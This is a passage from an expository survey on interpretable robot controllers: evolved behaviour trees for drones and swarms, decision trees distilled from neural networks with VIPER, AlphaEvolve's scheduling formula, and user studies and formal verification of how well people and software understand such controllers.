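Scheper and colleagues evolved a controller for the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram flapping-wing drone with two tiny cameras. The drone had to find a window 80 centimetres square in a wall of a room and fly through it. The controller only steered the drone left and right. Its conditions could test four quantities: how strongly the picture resembled a window, where the window was in the picture, how close the surroundings were overall, and whether they were closer on the left or the right. The drone estimated closeness from disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two camera images, which is larger for nearby objects.

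The fitness of a simulated flight was

$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the drone flew through the window} \\ \dfrac{1}{1+3|\mathbf{e}|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $|\mathbf{e}|$ is the distance in metres between the drone's final position and the centre of the window. A flight that ended one metre away scored 0.25, and one that ended three metres away scored 0.1. This gave the early trees some credit for getting closer. Each tree made six flights per generation from different starting points, and its fitness was the average. The computer kept a starting point until the four best trees all succeeded from it, then replaced it with a new one. Otherwise a tree's score could have changed merely because its starting points had.

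After 150 generations, the best tree had 32 nodes. Scheper and colleagues removed the nodes that had no effect on the behaviour, which left eight. These implemented the three rules in the example above: turn slightly right by default, turn hard right when the walls are close, and turn moderately left when a window is in view.

For comparison, Scheper and colleagues wrote a tree by hand (22 nodes according to the paper's text, 26 according to its results table). It kept the window in the centre of the picture, flew straight when nothing was near, turned left or right away from walls, and held its turn when a wall was very close. In simulation, the evolved tree succeeded from 88% of 250 random starting points and the hand-made tree from 82%. The hand-made tree had a known fault, since a drone that can turn either way may get trapped in a corner. They knew of published remedies but left the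 fault in as typical of human design, so the evolved tree was compared with a weaker tree than they could have built.

They then flew each tree 26 times on the real drone, after adjusting both for reality. The results were as follows.

| | Hand-made, simulated | Evolved, simulated | Hand-made, real | Evolved, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 82% | 88% | 46% | 54% |
| Mean flight time | 32 s | 40 s | 12 s | 16 s |
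| Mean approach angle | 21° | 34° | 16° | 37° |
| Mean distance from window centre | 0.08 m | 0.15 m | 0.12 m | 0.12 m |

In the real flights, the evolved tree succeeded 14 times and the hand-made one 12 times, a difference far too small to rank them. Two equally good controllers that each succeed half the time would differ by at least two successes in about two thirds of such comparisons. A person also controlled the drone's altitude throughout, although the abstract describes the flights as fully autonomous.

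The other rows of the table cover qualities that the fitness function left out. In simulation, the evolved tree took longer than the hand-made one, approached the window at a sharper angle and passed closer to the edge. Every successful flight scored 1, so evolution did not select for a quick, straight approach. In the real flights, the evolved tree was again slower and approached at a sharper angle, though the distances from the centre were equal. A supervisor standing near the window might well have preferred the hand-made tree.

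The evolved behaviour may have been easier to predict in one respect. On the real drone, it nearly always approached from about the middle of the room with the same right-then-left turn, while the hand-made tree approached from many directions. Scheper and colleagues did not ask observers to predict the flights.

### Repairing the tree for the real drone

At first, neither tree got the real drone through the window. The real DelFly could turn in a radius of 0.5 metres, compared with 1.25 in simulation, and its steering responded more than twice as fast. It also turned differently to the left and right. There were draughts around the window, and the test room measured 5 by 5 metres instead of 8 by 8.

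The researchers began by adjusting only the last part of the flight, where the drone was missing the window. This didn't work, because a good approach depended on where the previous turn away from a wall had left the drone. They then went through the tree branch by branch and tried to make each piece of behaviour look as it had in simulation:

1. The real cameras never recognised the window with the certainty that the evolved threshold required. The researchers relaxed the threshold until the window triggered the branch but other parts of the room were unlikely to.
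2. In the simulated room, the drone had begun to avoid walls at about 4 metres. They scaled this to about 2.5 metres for the smaller room and changed the wall threshold to match.
3. They weakened the steering command so that the real drone turned as widely as the simulated one.

These adjustments took about three flights of three minutes each, compared with eight flights for the larger, hand-made tree. Both trees then worked about half the time. The hand-made tree still got caught in corners on four of its 26 flights, which never happened with the evolved tree.

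Reading the tree helped because each of its numbers controlled something the researchers could see. If the drone turned too late, they knew which threshold to change, whereas in a neural network no single number would have been the obvious choice. But Scheper and colleagues did not try to repair a network, so we can't tell from their results how much time the tree saved. The comparison of three flights with eight suggests only that a small tree is quicker to tune than a larger one, based on one attempt with each.

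The people doing the repairs had also written the conditions, set up the simulation and watched the evolved flights in it. Someone who had only the eight nodes might have noticed that no rule used the window's position in the picture, which explains why the drone sometimes drifted off centre and lost sight of it, but they could not have seen that the timing of the turns suited a square room with a window in the middle of one wall.

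### From one robot to a swarm

Jones and colleagues' 2018 experiment used 25 kilobots, cheap robots a few centimetres wide that move on vibrating motors at about 8 millimetres per second. The robots started in a circular nest, separated from a food region by a 10-centimetre gap. A robot delivered one item each time it entered the food region and returned to the nest. The swarm's fitness was the number of items delivered, divided by the number it would deliver if every robot travelled straight back and forth across the gap for the whole test. Each of 25 runs evolved a population of 25 trees for 200 generations. The best tree scored 0.075 in simulation and about a quarter less, 0.058, in 20 trials with real robots, where the swarm still foraged.

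The tree was short enough to analyse by hand. Its main branch moved the robot forward until it reached food, and another branch made it turn left and move forward until it had left the food region. Working this out took some careful reading, however. The condition that began the main branch really meant "not in the food region", but it compared "send_signal" with "detected_food", which suggests that the robots were communicating. Nothing in the tree ever set "send_signal", so its value was always zero. Another condition compared a quantity with itself and was always true. A third always failed because it required the robot to get 59 millimetres closer to the nest in half a second, more than ten times as far as a kilobot can travel in that time. A reader would have to know the robot's speed to see this.

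A person who reads an evolved tree correctly learns only what one robot does. Jones and colleagues wrote that this is not enough to predict how the swarm will behave, because that depends on how the robots interact. They hoped that clearer controllers would eventually help with such predictions.

In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019), Jones, Winfield and colleagues moved the evolutionary algorithm onto the robots themselves. Nine small wheeled robots, each with a powerful onboard computer, had to push a blue frisbee towards one end of an arena. Each robot bred its own population of 256 behaviour trees and tested them in simulations of the whole swarm. It also broadcast its best tree, which the other robots could add to their own populations. Every two minutes, each robot replaced its controller with the best tree it had found. A run lasted 16 minutes, so the robots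 loaded their last controllers after 14.

Some of the swarms became good at the task within that time, but the results varied widely. On a scale where 1 would mean moving the frisbee at a robot's top speed, the average score in the last two minutes of the 20 runs was 0.085, compared with 0.21 in the robots' own simulations. In four runs, the swarm ended up moving the frisbee in the wrong direction. Jones and colleagues attribute the difference between simulation and reality to sampling error in 18 of the 20 runs. But the real score was lower than the simulated score in 19 runs, which would be very unlikely if the differences were random.

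They then chose a tree from one of the most successful runs, where it had spread to seven of the nine robots. It had 134 nodes. A program simplified it with rules that cannot change its behaviour, for example by deleting anything that follows a node that always fails within a sequence. To check the result, the researchers ran simulations with the original and the simplified tree and looked for any difference in the movements of the robots. Nine nodes remained. With the collision avoidance that every robot shared left out, they amounted to one formula for the direction in which the robot should go:

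$$\mathbf{v} = \begin{cases} (b_y - 20.7\,u_x,\;\; p_x + 6.5\,u_y) & \text{if the frisbee is straight ahead} \\ \mathbf{a} + 12.3\,\mathbf{b} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ points towards the frisbee if the robot can see it, $\mathbf{u}$ towards the wrong end of the arena and $\mathbf{p}$ towards the nearest obstacle, while $\mathbf{a}$ is a fixed direction 39 degrees to the left. The lower line is easy to follow. The robot circles left until it sees the frisbee, then steers towards it. Jones and colleagues admit that the upper line is not immediately clear. They compared the sizes of its terms and worked out that the compass direction $\mathbf{u}$ dominates. A robot facing the correct end drives forward and pushes, while one facing the wrong end turns on the spot and stops, so it never pushes the frisbee the wrong way.

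Simulations then showed that a robot on its own often pushed the frisbee round in a circle, but two robots side by side corrected each other and kept it roughly on course. Nobody could have read this directly from the tree. The swarm's score grew faster than the number of robots until there were seven.

This gave the researchers the idea of making a single robot steadier, so they adjusted four numbers in the tree by hand. A lone robot's score rose from 0.039 to 0.12, and the tree's average score in 1,000 simulations rose from 0.27 to 0.30. They measured the improvement only in simulation, and they didn't try an optimiser on the same four numbers, which might have found the improvement without any explanation.

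The analysis took place after the run. During the run, a supervisor would have had two minutes to read up to nine different trees before the robots loaded new ones. Automatic simplification would make this easier, and *Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms* (Jones, 2020) develops the method further and analyses more of the evolved trees. Even so, a robotics team needed a good deal of algebra and simulation to explain the nine-node tree.

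Other searches deliberately produce more than one controller, which leaves more to read. In *Learning Swarm Behaviors using Grammatical Evolution and Behavior Trees*, Neupane and Goodrich let each of 100 simulated agents evolve its own tree for tasks such as foraging and carrying objects together. When choosing a new tree, agents preferred those with many different behaviours, which works against short trees. The evolved swarms outperformed swarms with hand-written behaviours, and Neupane and Goodrich consider the diversity among the agents essential to this. Because the agents' trees differ, a supervisor who had studied one would still know little about the others.

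### Building controllers from named parts

A controller can also be easier to read if its actions are larger units, such as "go to nest" instead of "turn left". In *A Hierarchical Approach to Evolving Behaviour-Trees for Swarm Control* (2024), Montague, Hart and Paechter evolved trees at two levels for a simulated swarm of nine foraging robots. The lower-level trees produced six simple behaviours: going to and away from the nest, going to and away from food, and increasing and reducing the density of nearby robots. The upper-level tree used these behaviours as its actions.

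All the two-level controllers outperformed trees evolved directly from basic movements, given the same computing time. The best results came from giving the upper level eight versions of each behaviour, for a total of 48 actions. This probably makes the controller harder to read, because eight ways of moving share one name.

Montague and colleagues pruned one of the best trees by hand and described it in words. A robot with food first goes away from food, but if it still has food and isn't in the nest, it then goes to food, which doesn't make sense. They suggest that the search was using "go to food" just to propel the robot forwards or backwards. As with Godzik and colleagues' "stop" behaviour, the name doesn't show what the robot is using the behaviour for. To find out, a reader has to open the lower-level tree and watch it run.

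AutoMoDe, a family of methods from the Université libre de Bruxelles, avoids part of this problem because people write the modules it combines. In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015), an optimiser builds a finite state machine for e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots. It chooses from 12 preset modules, connects them and sets their parameters. Six modules are behaviours: explore, stop, move towards or away from a light, and move towards or away from other robots. The other six are conditions for changing state, such as reaching a black patch of floor or having many neighbours. A machine can have at most four states, each with at most four outgoing transitions, so its diagram always fits on a page.

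Francesca and colleagues compared this method with an evolved neural network and with human designers. Five doctoral researchers each invented a task for 20 robots, such as gathering in a shelter or spreading out into a connected network, without knowing which methods would be tested. The same researchers were the human designers, and they programmed one task freely and another using only the preset modules. The original version of AutoMoDe did better than the neural network and the researchers programming freely, but worse than the researchers using the modules. Chocolate, a version with a stronger optimiser, then did better than the researchers using the modules too. The two studies together took 350 runs with real robots.

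In these experiments, restricting controllers to a readable form did not reduce performance, and it even seems to have helped the human designers. One explanation is that a controller with fewer options cannot adapt as closely to a simulator's quirks. Scheper and colleagues cite an earlier AutoMoDe experiment in which a state machine and a neural network did about equally well in simulation, but only the network got significantly worse on real robots.

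The comparison is still a weak argument for readability itself. The network had no hidden units and just 50 adjustable numbers, so larger networks or better training might have done much better. The state machines also used behaviours that experts had already written, including obstacle avoidance, whereas the network had to learn everything from raw sensor readings. The advantage may come from those modules and not from the readable form. In later AutoMoDe work, behaviour trees were often no better than state machines. All these comparisons measured only how well the robots did their tasks, so they don't show how well anyone understood the robots.

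### Trees from videos and language models

Unlike the methods described so far, which start from a score, some methods build a tree from an example of the behaviour. *Understandable Controller Extraction from Video Observations of Swarms* (2022) evolves a tree to explain how an existing swarm moves. The fitness function uses eight measures of group behaviour to compare the observed motion with the motion that a candidate tree produces. In a test on 100 simulated swarms whose trees were known, the method recovered 75 exactly. In the other 25 cases, a person would have read a tree that differed from the one controlling the robots. Few studies of readable controllers check so directly whether the readable version matches the actual controller. *Video-to-BT* (2025) generates trees for assembly robots from videos of people doing the work.

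Recent research has largely turned to language models to write behaviour trees, according to *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026). In early systems, the model often only filled in a fixed template. Later systems wrote complete trees from a task description, and even small models, with fewer than seven billion parameters, could do so after training on good examples. *BTGenBot-2* (2026) continues this work with small models. The earlier systems often needed a ready-made list of the objects around the robot, but the method in *Learning Structured Robot Policies* works directly from images.

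In *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025), the prompt given to such a model describes the game, lists the available conditions and actions, states a tactic in words and explains the format of the tree. If the tree breaks the format, the model gets it back with a list of the errors and tries again. This check does not catch a tree that runs but carries out the wrong tactic.

For household robots, *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning* (2025) uses a model that handles both images and text to build trees for jobs such as making coffee or wiping a table. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) also combines trees with language models, and *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026) uses language models to create robot behaviour that responds to changes as they happen. Evolution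 is still used for other purposes. Hogg, Harvey and colleagues applied it to the supervisor's own strategy for guiding a swarm in *Evolving Behaviour Trees for Supervisory Control of Robot Swarms*.

A tree written from an instruction has a clear advantage over an evolved tree because the reader knows what it is supposed to do and can check each branch against that purpose. But a reader who expects the tree to match the instruction may overlook a branch that doesn't, particularly when the nodes have sensible names. A strange branch in an evolved tree at least gives the reader a reason to look more closely.

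### How readability holds up as trees grow

Scheper and colleagues, both Jones papers, and Montague and colleagues all present their trees as understandable, but none tested whether anyone else could understand them. In each case the researchers read their own tree, with full knowledge of the task, the robot and the simulator. The closest thing to an outside opinion is *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026), a study of people who use behaviour trees in their work. At one company, participants found trees easier to understand than the state machines their software had used before, but harder to start programming with. Practitioners also thought trees helped colleagues with different technical backgrounds discuss what a robot was doing.

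Not everyone agreed. One respondent found state machines easier to understand, and another noted that more people already know them. Two said that trees took effort to grasp at first, though both thought it worthwhile. One practitioner wrote that "it takes a while to rewire your brain" and that large trees can be intimidating, especially very detailed ones. These opinions come from people with time to study a tree at a desk. Only a comprehension test, like those tried with other readable models, would show whether a supervisor can use a tree.

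Scheper and colleagues expect trees to stay readable as tasks become more complex, because the nodes for each piece of behaviour sit together and a person can study one branch at a time. Jones and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018. Studying one branch can show a reader what it does, but not always how to repair it. The researchers repairing the DelFly's behaviour could not fix its approach to the window by adjusting only the branch that controlled it, because the approach's success depended on how the drone had avoided the last wall. A reader may have to keep more of these dependencies in mind as the number of branches grows.

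Simplification helps only when much of the tree is redundant, as in the frisbee tree, where it removed 93% of the nodes. After simplification, the window, foraging and frisbee trees that the researchers explained in detail had 8, 18 and 9 nodes, and each amounted to two or three rules. A drone that also had to control its altitude, save its battery and avoid other aircraft would need many more rules.

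## Small programs, formulas and decision trees, and whether people understand them

Researchers could explain their evolved behaviour trees only once the trees had shrunk to a handful of nodes. Other methods aim from the start for a compact controller, either a formula, a decision tree or a short program. Experiments with people only partly support the usual assumption behind these methods, that a controller is understandable if it is small enough.

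### Evolving a formula

Genetic programming is an evolutionary algorithm that breeds formulas or programs. It stores each formula as a tree, with operations such as addition at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. It can then swap parts of two formulas in the same way as it swaps branches of behaviour trees.

In cart-pole, a standard test, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Let $\theta$ be the angle at which the pole leans, $\omega$ the speed at which it is tipping and $x$ the position of the cart. One parent formula might set the force on the cart to $3\theta + x$ and another to $2\omega - x$. If crossover replaces the $x$ in the first formula with the $2\omega$ from the second, the child is $3\theta + 2\omega$. Anyone who knows what the symbols mean can see at a glance that this formula pushes the cart in the direction the pole is leaning,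 and harder if the pole is falling fast.

Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, evolved control formulas using records of a system's past behaviour. They built a model of the system from the records and tested the formulas in it, so no unfinished formula had to run the real system. For comparison, they also evolved formulas to imitate an existing controller that worked well but that nobody could read. On three benchmark tasks, including cart-pole, the formulas evolved for performance did better than the imitations. This is probably because a short formula cannot reproduce everything a complicated controller does, and a simple imitation score counts matching a trivial action as much as matching a vital one.

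### Copying a neural network into a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the sensor readings, and each answer leads to another question or to an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that an existing method for learning such trees by trial and error did poorly even on cart-pole. Neural networks are easier to train, so their own method, VIPER, trains a network first and then copies it into a tree:

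1. Train a neural network to do the task well. The network also estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward still to come if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and makes its usual choices afterwards.
2. Let the network play several games, and record each situation together with the action the network chose.
3. Draw training examples from this record at random, with odds proportional to a weight, $w(s)$, that reflects how much a wrong action would cost.
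4. Fit a decision tree to these examples with a standard algorithm, which repeatedly looks for the question that best separates the actions.
5. Let the new tree play the next games. Add the situations it gets into to the record, along with the action that the network would have chosen in each, and go back to step 3.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best.

The tree has to play for itself in step 5 because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would never reach. Without examples from those situations, the tree could not learn how to recover.

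The weight in step 3 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected reward if the network makes its own choice. The weight is therefore the difference between the network's choice and the worst possible action. Suppose a controller is playing Pong, a simple video game of table tennis. While the ball is moving away, the network might expect a final score of 20 with its preferred move and 19.9 with the worst one, which gives a weight of 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move might lose a point that the best move would win, so the estimates are 20 and 18 and the weight is 2. VIPER would then draw the second situation 20 times as often, and the tree would spend its limited number of questions on getting that one right.

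Bastani and colleagues use an artificial task to show how badly counting mismatches with the best controller can mislead. A player in a corridor earns the largest reward by walking left and turning off at one place. Counting mismatches would favour a controller that always walks left, which agrees with the best controller everywhere except at that turning but earns nothing, over one that always walks right, which disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a reward nearly as large as the largest.

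The same thing happened in an experiment that copied networks without weighting the situations. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a network to land a simulated spacecraft and copied it into several simpler forms. A decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of situations but earned only 45.6% of its score. Another copy, which calculates a weighted sum for each action and takes the highest, agreed with the network in 73% of situations and earned 198.4% of its score. The network evidently landed the spacecraft poorly, and some of this copy's different choices were better.

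VIPER's weights also made the trees much smaller. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues copied a Pong network with DAgger, the earlier method VIPER builds on, which weights all mismatches equally. The smallest trees that reached a given score were as follows.

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with DAgger | Nodes with VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 | 31 |
| 20 | 3,459 | 127 |
| 21 | 7,967 | 769 |

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) adjust the whole tree directly to earn more reward, instead of training it to copy another policy. Their results are competitive with those of imitation.

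### What a simpler controller costs

An engineer who wants a small controller can add a charge for size to the objective function. The optimiser then minimises

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \times \text{size}$$

where the loss is the shortfall in performance, the size might be the number of nodes in a tree or symbols in a formula, and $\lambda$ is the amount of performance the engineer would give up to remove one node. VIPER has no such charge, but its three Pong trees show how one would work. With the loss defined as 21 minus the score, the totals for three values of $\lambda$ are:

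| Nodes | Loss | Total, λ = 0.001 | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 21 | 21.03 | 21.31 | 30.3 |
| 127 | 1 | 1.13 | 2.27 | 39.1 |
| 769 | 0 | 0.77 | 7.69 | 230.7 |

The tree with the lowest total is chosen, so a very small $\lambda$ selects the 769-node tree, which plays perfectly, and a large $\lambda$ selects the 31-node tree. The 127-node tree is chosen for any $\lambda$ between about 0.0016 and 0.21. Going from 769 nodes to 127 removes 83% of the tree and lowers the score by one point out of 21, but removing another 96 nodes lowers it by 20 points. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) similarly reports that trees can lose some of their branches without an immediate loss of reward, until they become too simple for the task.

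Choosing $\lambda$ in advance is difficult for someone who doesn't yet know how much performance a simpler controller will lose. The alternative is to keep a Pareto front, which is the set of controllers for which no other controller is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. VIPER's three trees form such a front. DAgger's tree with 127 nodes is not on it, because it scores 0 and VIPER's tree of the same size scores 20. The people responsible for the system can then look at the whole front and decide whether one more point is worth 642 extra nodes.

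A front can also include controllers that no value of $\lambda$ would select. Suppose a fourth tree had 400 nodes and a score of 20.3. No other tree would be both smaller and better, so it would belong on the front. But for any value of $\lambda$, either the tree with 127 nodes or the one with 769 would have a lower total, so an engineer who relied on the penalty would never find this compromise.

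### Having a language model write the program

Crossover and mutation change a program at random, and most of the changes make it worse. A language model can instead propose the kind of change a programmer might try. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, combines such proposals with an evolutionary algorithm. An engineer supplies a description of the problem, a working program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. The system puts earlier programs from a database in a prompt, and the language model suggests modifications. The evaluator scores the modified programs, and the system stores the good ones as possible parents for the next round.

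This loop does not automatically favour short programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system can use length and complexity to keep the database varied, so that both short and long programs survive.

The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how Google used an early version to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if most of its processors are idle, so the idle capacity is stranded. AlphaEvolve started from the rule then in use and found a replacement that gives each suitable machine the score

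$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives.

The two fractions add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. A machine scores −2.4 if the job would take 20% of both, and −3.6 if it would take 80% of both. If the job would take 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory, the machine scores −4.75. It comes last of the three, even though it has plenty of room, because the job would use up its memory much faster than its processors.

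Engineers tested the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, checked it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then introduced it across the whole fleet. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

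According to the white paper, the engineers chose code over a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better. It was also easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, which they considered essential for such an important system. The rule is safe in another respect, since it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. However, the paper gives no figures for the learned controller and reports no test of how well engineers could predict the rule's choices.

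Even this short program has misleading names. The two shares called "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual" measure how much the job would take, but their names suggest how much would be left over. An engineer who relied on the names would get the preference for roomy machines backwards, although the printed formula makes the mistake easy to spot.

*ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a rival system, describes Google's scheduling improvement as a black box. That criticism better fits another AlphaEvolve result, a table of coefficients for multiplying matrices, because nobody can explain why those particular numbers work so well. Anyone can work through the scheduling rule by hand, but it is much harder to predict from the formula that it would recover 0.7% of the fleet, because that also depends on the mix of jobs and machines.

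Other researchers have since used this approach for control tasks. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model evolved short control programs that earned less average reward than neural networks but did better on safety-critical measures. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) uses a multimodal model for the same kind of search. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, and Beyer (2026), a Google Cloud product manager, promotes its human-readable output.

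A readable program doesn't remove the need to choose a good objective function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding goals that led it to valid solutions. Nor does a short rule always explain itself. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes programs that choose among methods for ordering factory jobs. One of its rules puts the jobs with the most work remaining first if

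$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

A reader first needs to know what the five abbreviations mean. $AO$, for example, reflects how many operations are available and $ST$ how much their durations vary. The reader then has to judge how five quantities that change throughout the day will balance out. The paper leaves studies with people to future work.

### What people do with a readable model

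*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, on whether clear models help people predict outputs and catch mistakes. The model estimated apartment prices in New York and was not a controller, but both skills matter to a supervisor.

The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups, four with a model and one without. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment and either showed or hid the weight it gave to each. All four versions predicted the same prices for ordinary apartments, so any difference between those four groups came from the presentation. After ten practice apartments, the participants with a model saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate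 of the price.

People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, even though they would have made better estimates on average by copying the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, which made its estimate far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, produced the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than the other groups, including those who saw no weights.

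The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and then made similar corrections whether the model was clear or hidden. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the clear model again corrected less if they had no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible numbers probably distracted people from the apartment. They add that people who can work out a model's prediction may stay too close to it in their own estimates.

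A supervisor who is busy tracing a drone's rule might also fail to notice that the situation is unusual. The experiments do not establish this, since they used laypeople, a single kind of formula and a task without time pressure. They also provide some evidence in favour of readable models. The researchers designed the misleading apartment after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, so reading the formula helped them find a weakness even though it did not help participants use the model.

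Studies with actual control policies (the reinforcement-learning term for controllers) are smaller and less demanding. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants, apparently 15 of them, rated decision trees and lists of rules as more usable and interpretable than a neural network, and worked through five problems faster with them. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), participants had to work out how a simulated car would accelerate and change lanes, three times each with a tree, a paragraph of text and a neural network. The tree and the paragraph were easier and significantly quicker to use than the network. But a neural network is a weak comparison, because working out its output by hand takes a lot of arithmetic.

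People's opinions of an explanation can also differ from how well they perform with it. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar, 2023) compared ways of explaining a self-driving car's decisions. Participants found plain-language explanations more usable, but understood the car's decisions better with a decision tree. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), which appears to report the same study, found an exception among people with little computing experience, who predicted about one more action correctly with text than with a tree. A format that suits engineers may therefore not suit supervisors.

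In one of the most recent studies, Qian and colleagues tested 50 participants on a decision tree that played Ms. Pac-Man. For each of four questions, participants had to trace the tree from some given feature values to the action it would take. They also rated how much they trusted the tree. The paper charts the answers but does not give the number that were correct.

The task could not have shown much understanding anyway, because someone can follow a path through the tree correctly without knowing whether the player is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and nobody knows what they stand for. One path checks whether feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and then chooses action 7. When the researchers asked a language model to explain this decision, it mostly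 repeated the comparisons in words.

The feature values in the published questions are mostly in the thousands, which does not fit the thresholds on that path, so it is unclear which tree the participants used. The tree shown in the paper was also cut to three levels for readability, but the reported scores came from the full tree. On Ms. Pac-Man the full tree matched the original network almost exactly, but this doesn't show that a tree small enough for people to trace would play as well.

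The same researchers' spacecraft tree is much easier to understand because its inputs have physical meanings. For example, one path fires the main engine when the craft is descending quickly and hardly rotating. The two trees are the same kind of model and have the same depth as printed, so the difference comes from what the inputs mean, which a count of nodes does not capture.

Many researchers nevertheless rely on such counts because experiments with people are expensive. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring interpretability by the time and memory a computer needs to run the controller. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* counts the leaves of the tree, but acknowledges that only user studies can show whether pruning helps.

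Newer studies in which people work with readable controllers often measure something other than understanding. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 20 volunteers played a cooperative cooking game with computer-controlled partners, and the researchers compared the teams' rewards. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) uses the same game, with trees that the players can read and modify. A good team score is valuable, but people can achieve one without understanding their partner's rules.

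### What software can verify

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly so that software could check them. They tested this on a simplified version of Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle. A 31-node tree got the maximum score in test games. They then expressed the tree and the ball's motion as equations and inequalities, and used a program called Z3 to search for any starting position from which the paddle would miss.

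Z3 found that the decision-tree controller could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers examined this case, located the part of the tree that chose a bad action, and added a node that chose a safer one. They also found that a slightly longer paddle would solve the problem. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller would never lose. The original neural network did not fail in the case Z3 had found, but the researchers could not tell whether it would fail in others.

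Software can also analyse trees that are far too large for people to follow. For the Pong tree with 769 nodes, software took less than three seconds in each of five situations to calculate how much the sensor readings could change before the tree might choose a different action. A program for checking neural networks, run on a separately trained network, took between 12 seconds and almost 11 minutes on four of those situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

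VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned 96% of the original network's reward. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can list the conditions behind any decision such a tree makes, but people cannot do the calculation themselves. A supervisor could use the list to investigate a strange action afterwards, but not to predict what the robot will do next.

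A proof covers only the stated property and relies on a model of the world, so someone has to check whether the property leaves out anything important. The Pong proof assumes that the ball never loses speed. The cart-pole proof uses simplified equations of motion and shows only that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps. Another cart-pole tree got a perfect score even though it was not stable, meaning that it would not reliably bring the pole back to rest. The score required only that the pole not fall too far.

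People also find it difficult to check whether a formal specification guarantees the result they want. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a notation for rules such as "stay out of this area for 20 steps, and reach the flag by step 30". Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey all the rules. Each person judged 30 cases, presented as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

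On average, participants answered 45% correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed the robots to lose, which are the ones a checker most needs to catch. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

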